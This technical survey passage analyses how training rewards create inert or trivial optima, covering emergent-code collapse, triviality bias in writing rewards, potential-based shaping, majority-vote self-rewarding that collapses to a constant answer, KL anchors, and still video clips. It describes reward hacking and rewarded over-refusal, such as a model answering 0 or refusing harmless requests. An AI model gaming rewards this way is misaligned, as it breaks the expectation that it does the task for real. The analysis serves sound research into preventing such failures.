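$$I(X; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is the entropy of all the outputs together, and the second is their average entropy once the input is known. For a deterministic encoder with discrete outputs, the second term is zero, so variety equals information. For a policy, subtracting the second term removes the variety that comes from chance.

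*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) tested a term of this kind. A speaker network sees a few examples of a rule that transforms a small coloured grid, then sends eight symbols from an invented alphabet of 32. An executor network sees only these symbols and a new grid, and must apply the rule to that grid. The speaker's reward depends on how well the executor does.

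This set-up has a degenerate solution in which the speaker sends the same message for every rule. Because the messages then carry no information, the executor learns to ignore them. The two networks would get a higher reward with a good code, so the constant message is not an inert optimum for them together. But while the executor ignores the messages, the speaker gets the same reward whatever it sends.

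Capone's remedy adds $-0.1\,[H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}]$ to the speaker's loss for each position in the message. Here $\bar p$ is the average distribution over symbols in a batch, and $\overline{H(p)}$ is the average entropy of the separate distributions. With two rules and two symbols, the bracket takes these values:

| Speaker's behaviour | $H(\bar p)$ | $\overline{H(p)}$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
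| Always sends A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses A or B at random | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Sends A for one rule and B for the other | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The information term rewards a speaker only when its message depends on what it sees, whereas an entropy bonus would reward random messages as much as informative ones.

Capone measured how often the executor produced exactly the right grid for three-step transformations that were absent from training:

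| Training | Correct on new three-step rules |
|---|---|
| All rules from the start | 2.3% |
| Pairs, then single operations, then triples | 3.2% |
| All rules from the start, with the information term | 15.0% |
| Single operations, then pairs, then triples | 15.8% |

Starting with single operations worked about as well as the information term. In that first stage, a constant message does measurably worse than an informative one, so the speaker never settles on it. Training on all the rules at once still failed when each symbol received separate credit, and when each episode used more samples.

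Using more names achieved little when the names didn't convey information about the rule. When Capone based the speaker's reward only on the cells that a rule changes, the speaker used 13 to 16 different names for the 30 basic operations, up from six or seven. Half of the operations still shared one name, and accuracy on the new rules was 1.9%. Across 50 runs, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.92 with how often the message identified the rule.

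In a small pilot with two copies of a 500-million-parameter language model, the code collapsed in all four runs with the staged order. The information term produced an informative code in seven of the eight checkpoints tested. These solved 6% to 8% of the new rules, compared with 1.3% for a control. The pilot's reward differed from the main experiment's, so their results aren't directly comparable.

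Capone could not predict which families of rules would collapse. Training on all the rules at once collapsed the code for most subsets of the original 30 operations, but not for one random subset of 17. A separate library of 17 other operations never collapsed. Four possible explanations failed:

- the number of operations,
- how easily the speaker could confuse them,
- how much partial credit one operation's output earned when another was correct,
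- how much the message was worth to the executor.

A designer therefore can't tell in advance whether a task needs the remedy. Adding it anyway seems reasonable, since Capone found no drawback where collapse did not occur. Preventing collapse also doesn't guarantee a rich code. With 239 rule families, a decoder identified the family from the message 9% of the time, and adding the information term at its usual weight barely changed this.

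An information term also doesn't measure whether the output depends on the input in a useful way. When Ding rewarded a network for using both answers equally often, its answers began to vary with the input but were unrelated to the sums. The encoder that copied background noise and ignored the moving dot had the same problem. A generator that draws a still horse for one prompt and a still lake for another already conveys plenty of information about its prompts, so information terms discourage outputs that ignore the input but not videos in which nothing moves.

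### Subtracting what a trivial output would earn

If doing nothing earns a reward of 0.9, subtracting 0.9 from every reward lowers the inert output's score to 0 but doesn't change which output scores best, because every other output loses the same amount. To change the order, the correction has to subtract more from trivial outputs than from others.

*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a correction for training models to write. The method starts with a confidence reward, computed by a frozen specialist model $\pi_s$ fine-tuned on good writing. The reward for each token $y$ in context $s$ is $\log \pi_s(y \mid s)$.

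They first prove that this reward favours predictable text. In a given context, the expected reward is an average of the log-probabilities the specialist assigns to the tokens, weighted by how often the policy chooses each one. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the best policy always picks the specialist's most probable token. If the specialist gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, choosing them in those proportions earns −1.03 on average, while always choosing the most probable earns −0.69. The researchers call the resulting drift toward formulaic prose "triviality bias". The best policy can still write different things for different prompts, so this is closer to entropy collapse than to a stock reply.

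To correct it, they compare the specialist with a generalist $\pi_b$, the same model before it was fine-tuned on good writing:

$$\phi = \log\frac{\pi_s(y \mid s)}{\pi_b(y \mid s)}, \qquad r = \log \pi_s(y \mid s) + k\,\big(1 - \pi_s(y \mid s)\big)^{\lambda}\,\phi$$

The log-ratio $\phi$ subtracts the generalist's log-probability from the specialist's, so it is positive only for tokens that the specialist finds more likely. The factor in front of it, which they call a gate, switches the correction off when the specialist is nearly certain. They use $k = 3$ and $\lambda = 2$, and add 0.00001 to both probabilities in the ratio to keep it finite. Four kinds of token show the effect:

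| Token | $\pi_s$ | $\pi_b$ | Confidence reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable to both models | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Typical of good writing | 0.30 | 0.05 | −1.20 | 1.43 |
| Equally likely in any writing | 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Less likely in good writing | 0.05 | 0.30 | −3.00 | −7.85 |

Under the confidence reward, the predictable token wins. After the correction, the token typical of good writing wins.

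Wang and colleagues also argue that the correction gives varied sequences a higher reward than predictable ones, but they derive this by treating $\phi$ as always positive and ignoring the lower confidence of varied text. For example, a token that is equally likely under both models receives a reward of −1.20, while a near-certain token receives about 0. Their proof of triviality bias also applies to the corrected reward, because it is still a fixed score for each token in a given context. The best policy for one context therefore still chooses a single token every time, although the correction changes which one.

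For training, they average the reward over each answer's tokens and use GRPO with eight outputs per prompt, plus the reference text from the dataset. Including the reference can supply a learning signal even when all eight outputs are identical. If the reference gets a higher reward than the outputs, its advantage is +2.83 and each output's is −0.35. If it gets a lower reward, the signs are reversed, so including the reference helps only when the reward function correctly scores it as better than the outputs.

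They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, using half of a set of 20,000 writing samples for fine-tuning and the prompts from the other half for reinforcement learning. These are scores for long-form writing and for literature and arts:

| Version | Long-form writing | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 83.1 | 63.1 |
| Confidence reward | 84.5 | 64.6 |
| Corrected reward | 86.3 | 67.8 |
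| Corrected, without the gate | 81.5 | 62.7 |
| Correction alone, without the confidence reward | 76.2 | 60.1 |
| Corrected, without the reference text | 85.7 | 66.6 |

The corrected reward beat the confidence reward on all nine writing measures. In mathematics, it raised another 7-billion-parameter model's average on six tests from 48.9 to 50.2. The model's entropy still fell during training, but more slowly.

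To see what the correction rewards, the researchers had three language models pick out the best sentences in 10,000 texts. The sentences with the highest corrected rewards matched 35.8% of these choices, while those with the highest confidence rewards matched 20.7%.

However, without the gate, the subtraction made the model worse than fine-tuning alone. A weaker correction, with $k = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, scored 83.7 on long-form writing, below the 84.5 without correction. The researchers chose their settings on the same benchmarks they report, and language models judged all the writing, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The confidence reward also improved most scores over 1,000 updates, so these experiments show a mild loss of variety rather than a full collapse.

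A video reward could likewise be a clip's score minus the score of a copy that repeats its first frame. A still clip would earn exactly 0, and a moving clip would earn more only if its motion improved the score. In tests by Hristov and colleagues, V-JEPA 2's prediction errors were usually lower for well-simulated motion than for frozen copies, so good motion would usually earn a positive reward. But with a score that is usually higher for frozen copies, such as VideoReward's motion-quality score, most moving clips would earn less than 0 and the still clip would remain the best.

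### Why potential-based shaping cannot remove an inert optimum

Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn, which is called reward shaping. These rewards can go wrong in the same way as other rewards for activity. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent earned a reward for riding toward its goal but received no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

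Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure closeness to the goal. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Moving closer to the goal earns a reward, and moving away costs one. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged. Over $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

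$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The last potential vanishes over an unlimited time if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

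This includes the order of an inert policy and its rivals. If $J(\pi_0) \ge J(\pi)$ before shaping, then

$$J(\pi_0) - \Phi(s_0) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - \Phi(s_0)$$

after it. The beginner robot that averaged −2 points per trip and 0 for standing still is an example. If its starting state has a potential of −4, a trip averages 2 and standing still earns 4. Standing still is ahead by the same 2 points as before.

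*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual convention for episodes that end, which is to set the potential to zero at every final state. Otherwise the robot could drive halfway, stop there and keep the bonus for its progress. That might get the robot moving, but the theorem would no longer apply, and the new best policy would be to stop halfway.

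Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change of this kind that preserves the best policy in every environment. If the best policy is to do nothing, a designer who wants to fix that needs a reward that changes the best policy, and the new best policy may also be bad, such as riding in circles.

For a language model that gives one answer per episode, potential-based shaping subtracts an amount that depends only on the prompt. Like subtracting the do-nothing baseline, this does not change how answers to that prompt rank.

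Shaping can still change how an agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of the value of its actions. A good potential could therefore lead the mountain-car agent to the hilltop, where the reward was already highest, but could not get a robot moving if the robot's penalties made standing still the best policy.

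## Remedies that act on the course of training

Potential-based shaping can help an agent find a good policy, but it doesn't remove a bad optimum. Stop-gradients and slow teachers have the same limitation in self-supervised learning. SimSiam and BYOL, which use these methods, usually avoid the constant solution, even though it still has the lowest possible loss. Whether such methods can also protect a reward depends on where the reward comes from.

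Stop-gradients and slow teachers limit an encoder's ability to lower its loss by moving its own target. With a fixed penalty on acceleration, the generator has no such target to move. The formula stays the same however the generator changes, so a frozen clip always scores best, and neither device would change its lead. Nor would they change the advantage of refusing under a harm classifier that gives every refusal a perfect score.

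Stop-gradients and slower targets can matter only when the policy helps compute its own reward, as in majority voting. Even there, a stop-gradient adds nothing to the usual training, because GRPO uses the reward only as a multiplier and so already treats the majority answer as fixed during each update. The target changes between updates, when the policy produces new answers and a new majority. SimSiam without its predictor collapses in a similar way despite its stop-gradient. A slower target is therefore the more promising of the two.

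### What a fixed target changes

Ding's model, in which many problems share weights, can show what a slower target might do. Suppose half the problems have a 62% chance of the answer "plus" and the other half a 38% chance, and a random shift raises these to 66% and 42%. With majority votes among three samples, the problems that lean toward plus push the shared weights toward plus with a strength of 0.072. The others push back with a strength of only 0.039, so the shift grows.

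If a frozen teacher has labelled each problem, a problem with probability $p$ of plus pushes toward its label with strength $p(1-p)$. The problems labelled plus push with strength 0.224 and those labelled minus push the other way with strength 0.244, so the shift shrinks.

A frozen teacher also changes which policy scores best. If the teacher's most common answer is 0 on 3% of the problems, a policy that always answers 0 earns 0.03 on average. A policy that reproduces all the teacher's most common answers, including its mistakes, earns 1. With a slow teacher, this protection can be temporary. If the policy answers 0 for long enough, the teacher will too, and always answering 0 will earn the full reward again.

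### Co-rewarding

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tested a slow teacher on language models, citing BYOL and DINO as inspiration. For each mathematics problem, the policy and the teacher write eight answers each. The teacher's most common answer becomes the label, and GRPO rewards the policy's answers that match it. After each step $k$, the teacher's weights move toward the policy's:

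$$\bar\theta_k = \alpha_k\,\bar\theta_{k-1} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_k$$

The coefficient $\alpha_k$ starts at 0.99 and rises almost to 1, so the teacher changes more and more slowly.

They also tried a version without a teacher. Another language model reworded each problem, and the policy's majority answer to one wording became the label for the other. Always answering 0 still earns the full reward under this scheme. Training was stable on MATH, which has 7,500 problems, but collapsed on DAPO-14k, which has about 14,100. The researchers suggest this is because the reworded MATH problems differed more from the originals. But the DAPO-14k runs were also longer, and Ding's theory predicts more collapse with more problems.

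The version with the slow teacher stayed stable on both sets. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, after training on DAPO-14k:

| Source of labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.6% | 87.2% | 61.8% |
| Policy's majority vote, before collapse | 78.6% | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| Frozen teacher | 78.0% | 88.4% | 51.7% |
| Slow teacher | 80.6% | 94.0% | 54.4% |

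The frozen teacher did nearly as well as the slow one, which suggests that most of the stability comes from separating the labels from the current policy. Updating the teacher improves the labels. With a smaller model, a frozen teacher's labels stayed about 25% accurate, while a slow teacher's labels became steadily more accurate.

Without a teacher, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500 collapsed under majority voting, from 73.4% to 2.8%. Its score on CRUX, a test of reasoning about programs, fell only from 53.0% to 52.8%. In one example of this collapse, a model correctly worked out that the answer was 142, then gave its final answer as 0.

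A slow teacher helps much less when developers can choose the best checkpoint from each run. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, repeated the comparison on four models, testing every 20 steps on a validation set with known answers. Co-rewarding's average score over eight benchmarks was 0 to 0.7 points higher than that of plain majority voting.

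Wang and colleagues also address a source of noise in majority voting. The same correct answer can earn 1 in one group and 0 in another, depending on the other answers the policy samples. Averaging each answer's reward over many possible groups raised majority voting's results by 1.7 to 2.6 points. Training also stayed stable for a full pass through the data without a slow teacher, although a constant answer would still earn the full reward in every group.

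### A slow model with a quarter of the votes

*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines the votes of the policy and a slow model. Of every 32 answers to a problem, 24 come from the policy and eight from the slow model. If 17 of the policy's answers agree, they form a majority whatever the slow model answers, so the slow model can affect the label only while the policy is still divided.

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on MATH without the answers. With ordinary majority voting, its accuracy on MATH500 peaked at 79.2% but fell to 47.5% by the end of training. With M-GRPO, it ended at 79.7%, only half a point above that peak. The gap was larger on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where M-GRPO scored 27.1% and the best majority-voting checkpoint scored 19.7%.

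Sampling 64 answers per problem instead of 16 raised the peak accuracy of ordinary majority voting from 75.2% to 79.2%, but accuracy still collapsed later.

Bai and colleagues also discard answers with unusually low entropy, which may reflect premature confidence. For example, if the middle half of the entropies for a problem runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the cutoff is $0.4 - 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.25$. This filter hardly changed the final accuracy on MATH500. It raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 12.5% to 14.6% but lowered it on a set of science questions from 37.7% to 35.5%.

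### Prevention or delay

Co-rewarding's runs lasted 100 to 330 steps. Under its update schedule, the starting weights still make up about 61% of the teacher after 100 steps and 20% after 330. The experiments therefore don't show what happens once the starting weights make up almost none of the teacher.

Other self-generated rewards have failed late in training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that all but one of the tested models deteriorated under prolonged training. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, remained stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. In He and colleagues' experiments, the most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps. A few hundred stable steps are therefore weak evidence that a slow teacher prevents collapse permanently.

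A delay may sometimes be enough, though. In Ding's model, a small shared shift shrinks once the policy is more than 79% confident in its answer to each problem. Simulated models that started this confident never collapsed, even when trained for much longer. A slow teacher might therefore only need to keep the labels for different problems apart until the policy has settled on its answers. Ding did not test this, and in a real network the shared weights keep changing, so early confidence doesn't guarantee stability.

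Settled answers can also be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on hard competition problems where nearly all the majority answers were wrong. Agreement rose to almost 100% while accuracy fell to zero. A slow teacher that started as a copy of this model would have given it the same wrong labels.

### Other ways to separate a policy from its target

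In *Co-RL* (2026), two different models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supply rewards for each other. At the end of training, both were about 22 percentage points more accurate on MATH-500 than with majority voting on their own answers. If both models always answered 0, they would still earn the full reward, but neither could reach that state alone.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply something close to a stop-gradient. They reward each solution according to how many others in its group reach the same answer, but leave the final answer's tokens out of the update, so training acts only on the reasoning and the formatting. This seems well suited to a model whose reasoning reaches 142 but which then answers 0.

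Across three models, the method's average score on nine benchmarks was 0.3 to 2.6 points above that of the best majority-voting checkpoint, and within 0.7 points of training with correct answers. The method makes collapse harder but doesn't rule it out, because a constant answer would still earn the highest reward and updates to the reasoning also change weights that the model uses to write its answer.

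*LoopRPT* (2026) tests slow teachers on a different kind of language model, which runs its layers repeatedly and learns when to stop. With no teacher, the model learned to stop early and its accuracy collapsed. A fixed teacher prevented the most severe loss of accuracy, and a slow teacher gave the best results. The run without a teacher also had no KL penalty, so the missing teacher may not be the only cause of the collapse.

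### How far an anchor can hold a policy

A KL penalty can help even when the reward comes from outside the policy. Strictly speaking, it changes the objective as well as the course of training, but it doesn't change how the reward ranks outputs. For one prompt, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to output $y$. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

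To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

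Suppose that the reference model refuses a harmless request 2% of the time, and that a refusal scores 1 point more than any other reply. The penalty multiplies the odds of refusing by $e^{1/\beta}$:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.998 |

An anchor protects better against outputs that the reference model hardly ever produces. If the refusal's reference probability were one in a million, its probability at $\beta = 0.1$ would be only about 2%.

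Co-rewarding with a slow teacher includes a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. With a reward gap of 1, the formula would multiply the odds by $e^{1000}$. This is only a rough estimate because GRPO rescales rewards, but a penalty this weak can hardly explain the method's stability. Stronger penalties may matter more. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that a small Phi model tended to collapse when trained without a KL penalty.

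An anchor loses its hold if developers reset the reference model to the latest policy after every round. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a version of this in which the reward is the logarithm of the previous policy's own probability. Each round then produces

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, training squares each probability and rescales the results. Three answers that start at 50%, 30% and 20% move to 66%, 24% and 11%, then to 87%, 11% and 2%.

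Fu and colleagues prove that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds, and they offer this to explain why self-rewarding works. But they measure a model's quality by the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the model's most likely answer, so a model that always answers 0 with certainty gets the best possible value, 1. The theorem therefore explains why models become consistent, but not why they would become correct.

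### When the reference model is already inert

Anchors hinder training when the reference model has the fault that training is supposed to remove. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmless request 90% of the time, and the developer has corrected the reward so that an answer scores 1 point more than a refusal. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy still refuses 55% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 reduces this to 14%. If the reference model never answers, no finite reward can make the best policy answer, because the formula multiplies the reference model's probability of answering, which is zero.

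According to *SHIFT*, this can happen with video generators. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to weaken motion in models that animate a still image, because the usual loss gives them no specific reason to preserve it. *SHIFT* therefore replaces the reference model with real data:

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{data}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

One remedy anchors training to real data by adding the ordinary denoising loss on real videos to a reward-weighted loss on generated ones. *SHIFT* attributes weakened motion to this same kind of denoising loss, so the reward still has to encourage movement. A real-data anchor alone did not preserve motion in *CoRe*'s fixed-reward experiment.

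### Retraining the reward model

*CoRe* keeps retraining the reward model on the generator's latest clips. The generator is a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, and the reward model applies a small scoring network to features from the generator's layers. In each cycle, the scoring network gets ten updates and the generator gets one.

Retraining alone did not prevent collapse. The researchers first gave the generator a fixed target score of 0.9. At the higher of two learning rates, dynamic degree fell from 83.72 at step 350 to 70.83 at step 400 and 16.67 at step 450. At the lower rate, it fell from 89.67 at step 300 to 19.44 at step 750. Scores for consistency and smoothness rose as the clips became still.

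*CoRe* also tried averaging the generator's weights over time. When training resumed from step 300, dynamic degree after 100 steps was 58.33 with averaging and 47.22 without it. The averaged copy always lags behind the generator, which may be why its motion declined later. *CoRe*'s published algorithm uses the averaged copy only for evaluation.

The full method changes three things. For each prompt, the reward model sees a generated clip $g$, a preferred real clip $x^+$ and a real clip of lower quality $x^-$, for example one with little or unstable motion. If $\ell$ is the score before conversion to a number between 0 and 1, the reward model minimizes

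$$\log\big(1+e^{\ell(g)-\ell(x^+)}\big) + 0.5\,\log\big(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)}\big)$$

Without the second term, the reward model could succeed just by detecting signs that a clip is artificial. It would also have little left to learn once generated clips looked real. The low-quality real clips require it to judge quality as well. Some of them are motionless, so the model also learns to give lower scores to clips that lack motion.

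The generator then minimizes

$$\max\big(0,\; \text{sg}[\ell(x^+)] - \ell(g)\big) + \lambda\Big(1 - e^{-\lVert z(g) - \text{sg}[z(x^+)]\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\Big) + 1.5\,L_{\text{data}}$$

where $z$ stands for the features that the reward model reads and $L_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary loss on real video. The first term sets a relative target, which the generator meets when its clip scores as high as the real one. The second, called the kernel anchor, keeps the features of the two clips close together.

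The reward model uses the generator's own layers, so without stop-gradients the generator could reduce its loss by lowering the real clip's score or by moving the real clip's features. The researchers did not test the method without stop-gradients, so it is unknown how much the stop-gradients contribute.

To compare the targets, they started several runs from the same partly trained model:

| Version | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality |
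|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| Fixed target | 56.9 | 64.1 |
| Relative target | 69.4 | 65.9 |
| Relative target and kernel anchor, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 81.9 | 61.2 |
| Relative target and kernel anchor, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 84.7 | 61.5 |

The relative target stopped the loss of motion. Real and generated clips both scored about 0.55, so the generator never reached the fixed target of 0.9 and the reward pushed it at every step. With the relative target, the reward did not push it on 44% of steps.

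The kernel anchor increased motion. It compares each generated clip with a real clip for the same prompt, and the researchers found that the generator copied the real clip's camera and object movements. The real clip provides outside information about how much should move, which a fixed minimum for motion does not. *CoRe* penalizes a still clip whose features differ from those of its moving counterpart, so it changes which clips score best as well as guiding training. No experiment isolates the effect of the low-quality real clips.

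In its main results, *CoRe* reports a dynamic degree of 86.72 at step 600 for the full method, somewhat above both values in its appendix. It also gives two values for the fixed reward at step 500, 54.17 and 67.06. Despite these discrepancies, every reported value for the full method is well above the original generator's. But the follow-up was short, and one of the runs that later collapsed had a dynamic degree of 89.67 at step 300.

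Some methods for training language models also retrain the grader. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the policy alongside a rubric, a set of criteria for grading the policy's answers. An earlier method alternated between training the two on a fixed schedule. Between 27% and 32% of its groups gave no training signal up to step 800, and 44% gave none by step 1,000. The new method switches in response to events during training, and its share of groups without a signal stayed near 24.5%. It also leaves uninformative groups out of the policy's updates and improves the rubric using groups where the rubric failed.

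### Stopping early and selecting outputs

Early stopping means ending training before the outputs deteriorate, or returning to a checkpoint saved before they did. In the M-GRPO experiments, it would have prevented majority voting's fall from 79.2% to 47.5%. Choosing the best checkpoint normally requires some problems with known answers, which label-free training is meant to do without.

Some warning signs don't require labels. Ye and colleagues counted the distinct final answers in each batch and found that the number dropped rapidly as accuracy collapsed. Similarly, a video developer can track the share of clips that contain motion. However, early stopping doesn't help when an inert output becomes more common from the start of training, because there may be no better checkpoint than the initial one.

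Best-of-$N$ selection avoids training altogether by generating $N$ outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. If an inert output scores highest and has probability $q$, the chance of selecting it is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

The refusal with a probability of 0.02 is selected 28% of the time when $N$ is 16 and 73% of the time when $N$ is 64. If its probability were one in a million, it would be selected only about 0.006% of the time when $N$ is 64. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that selecting among ordinary video edits did not noticeably reduce motion.
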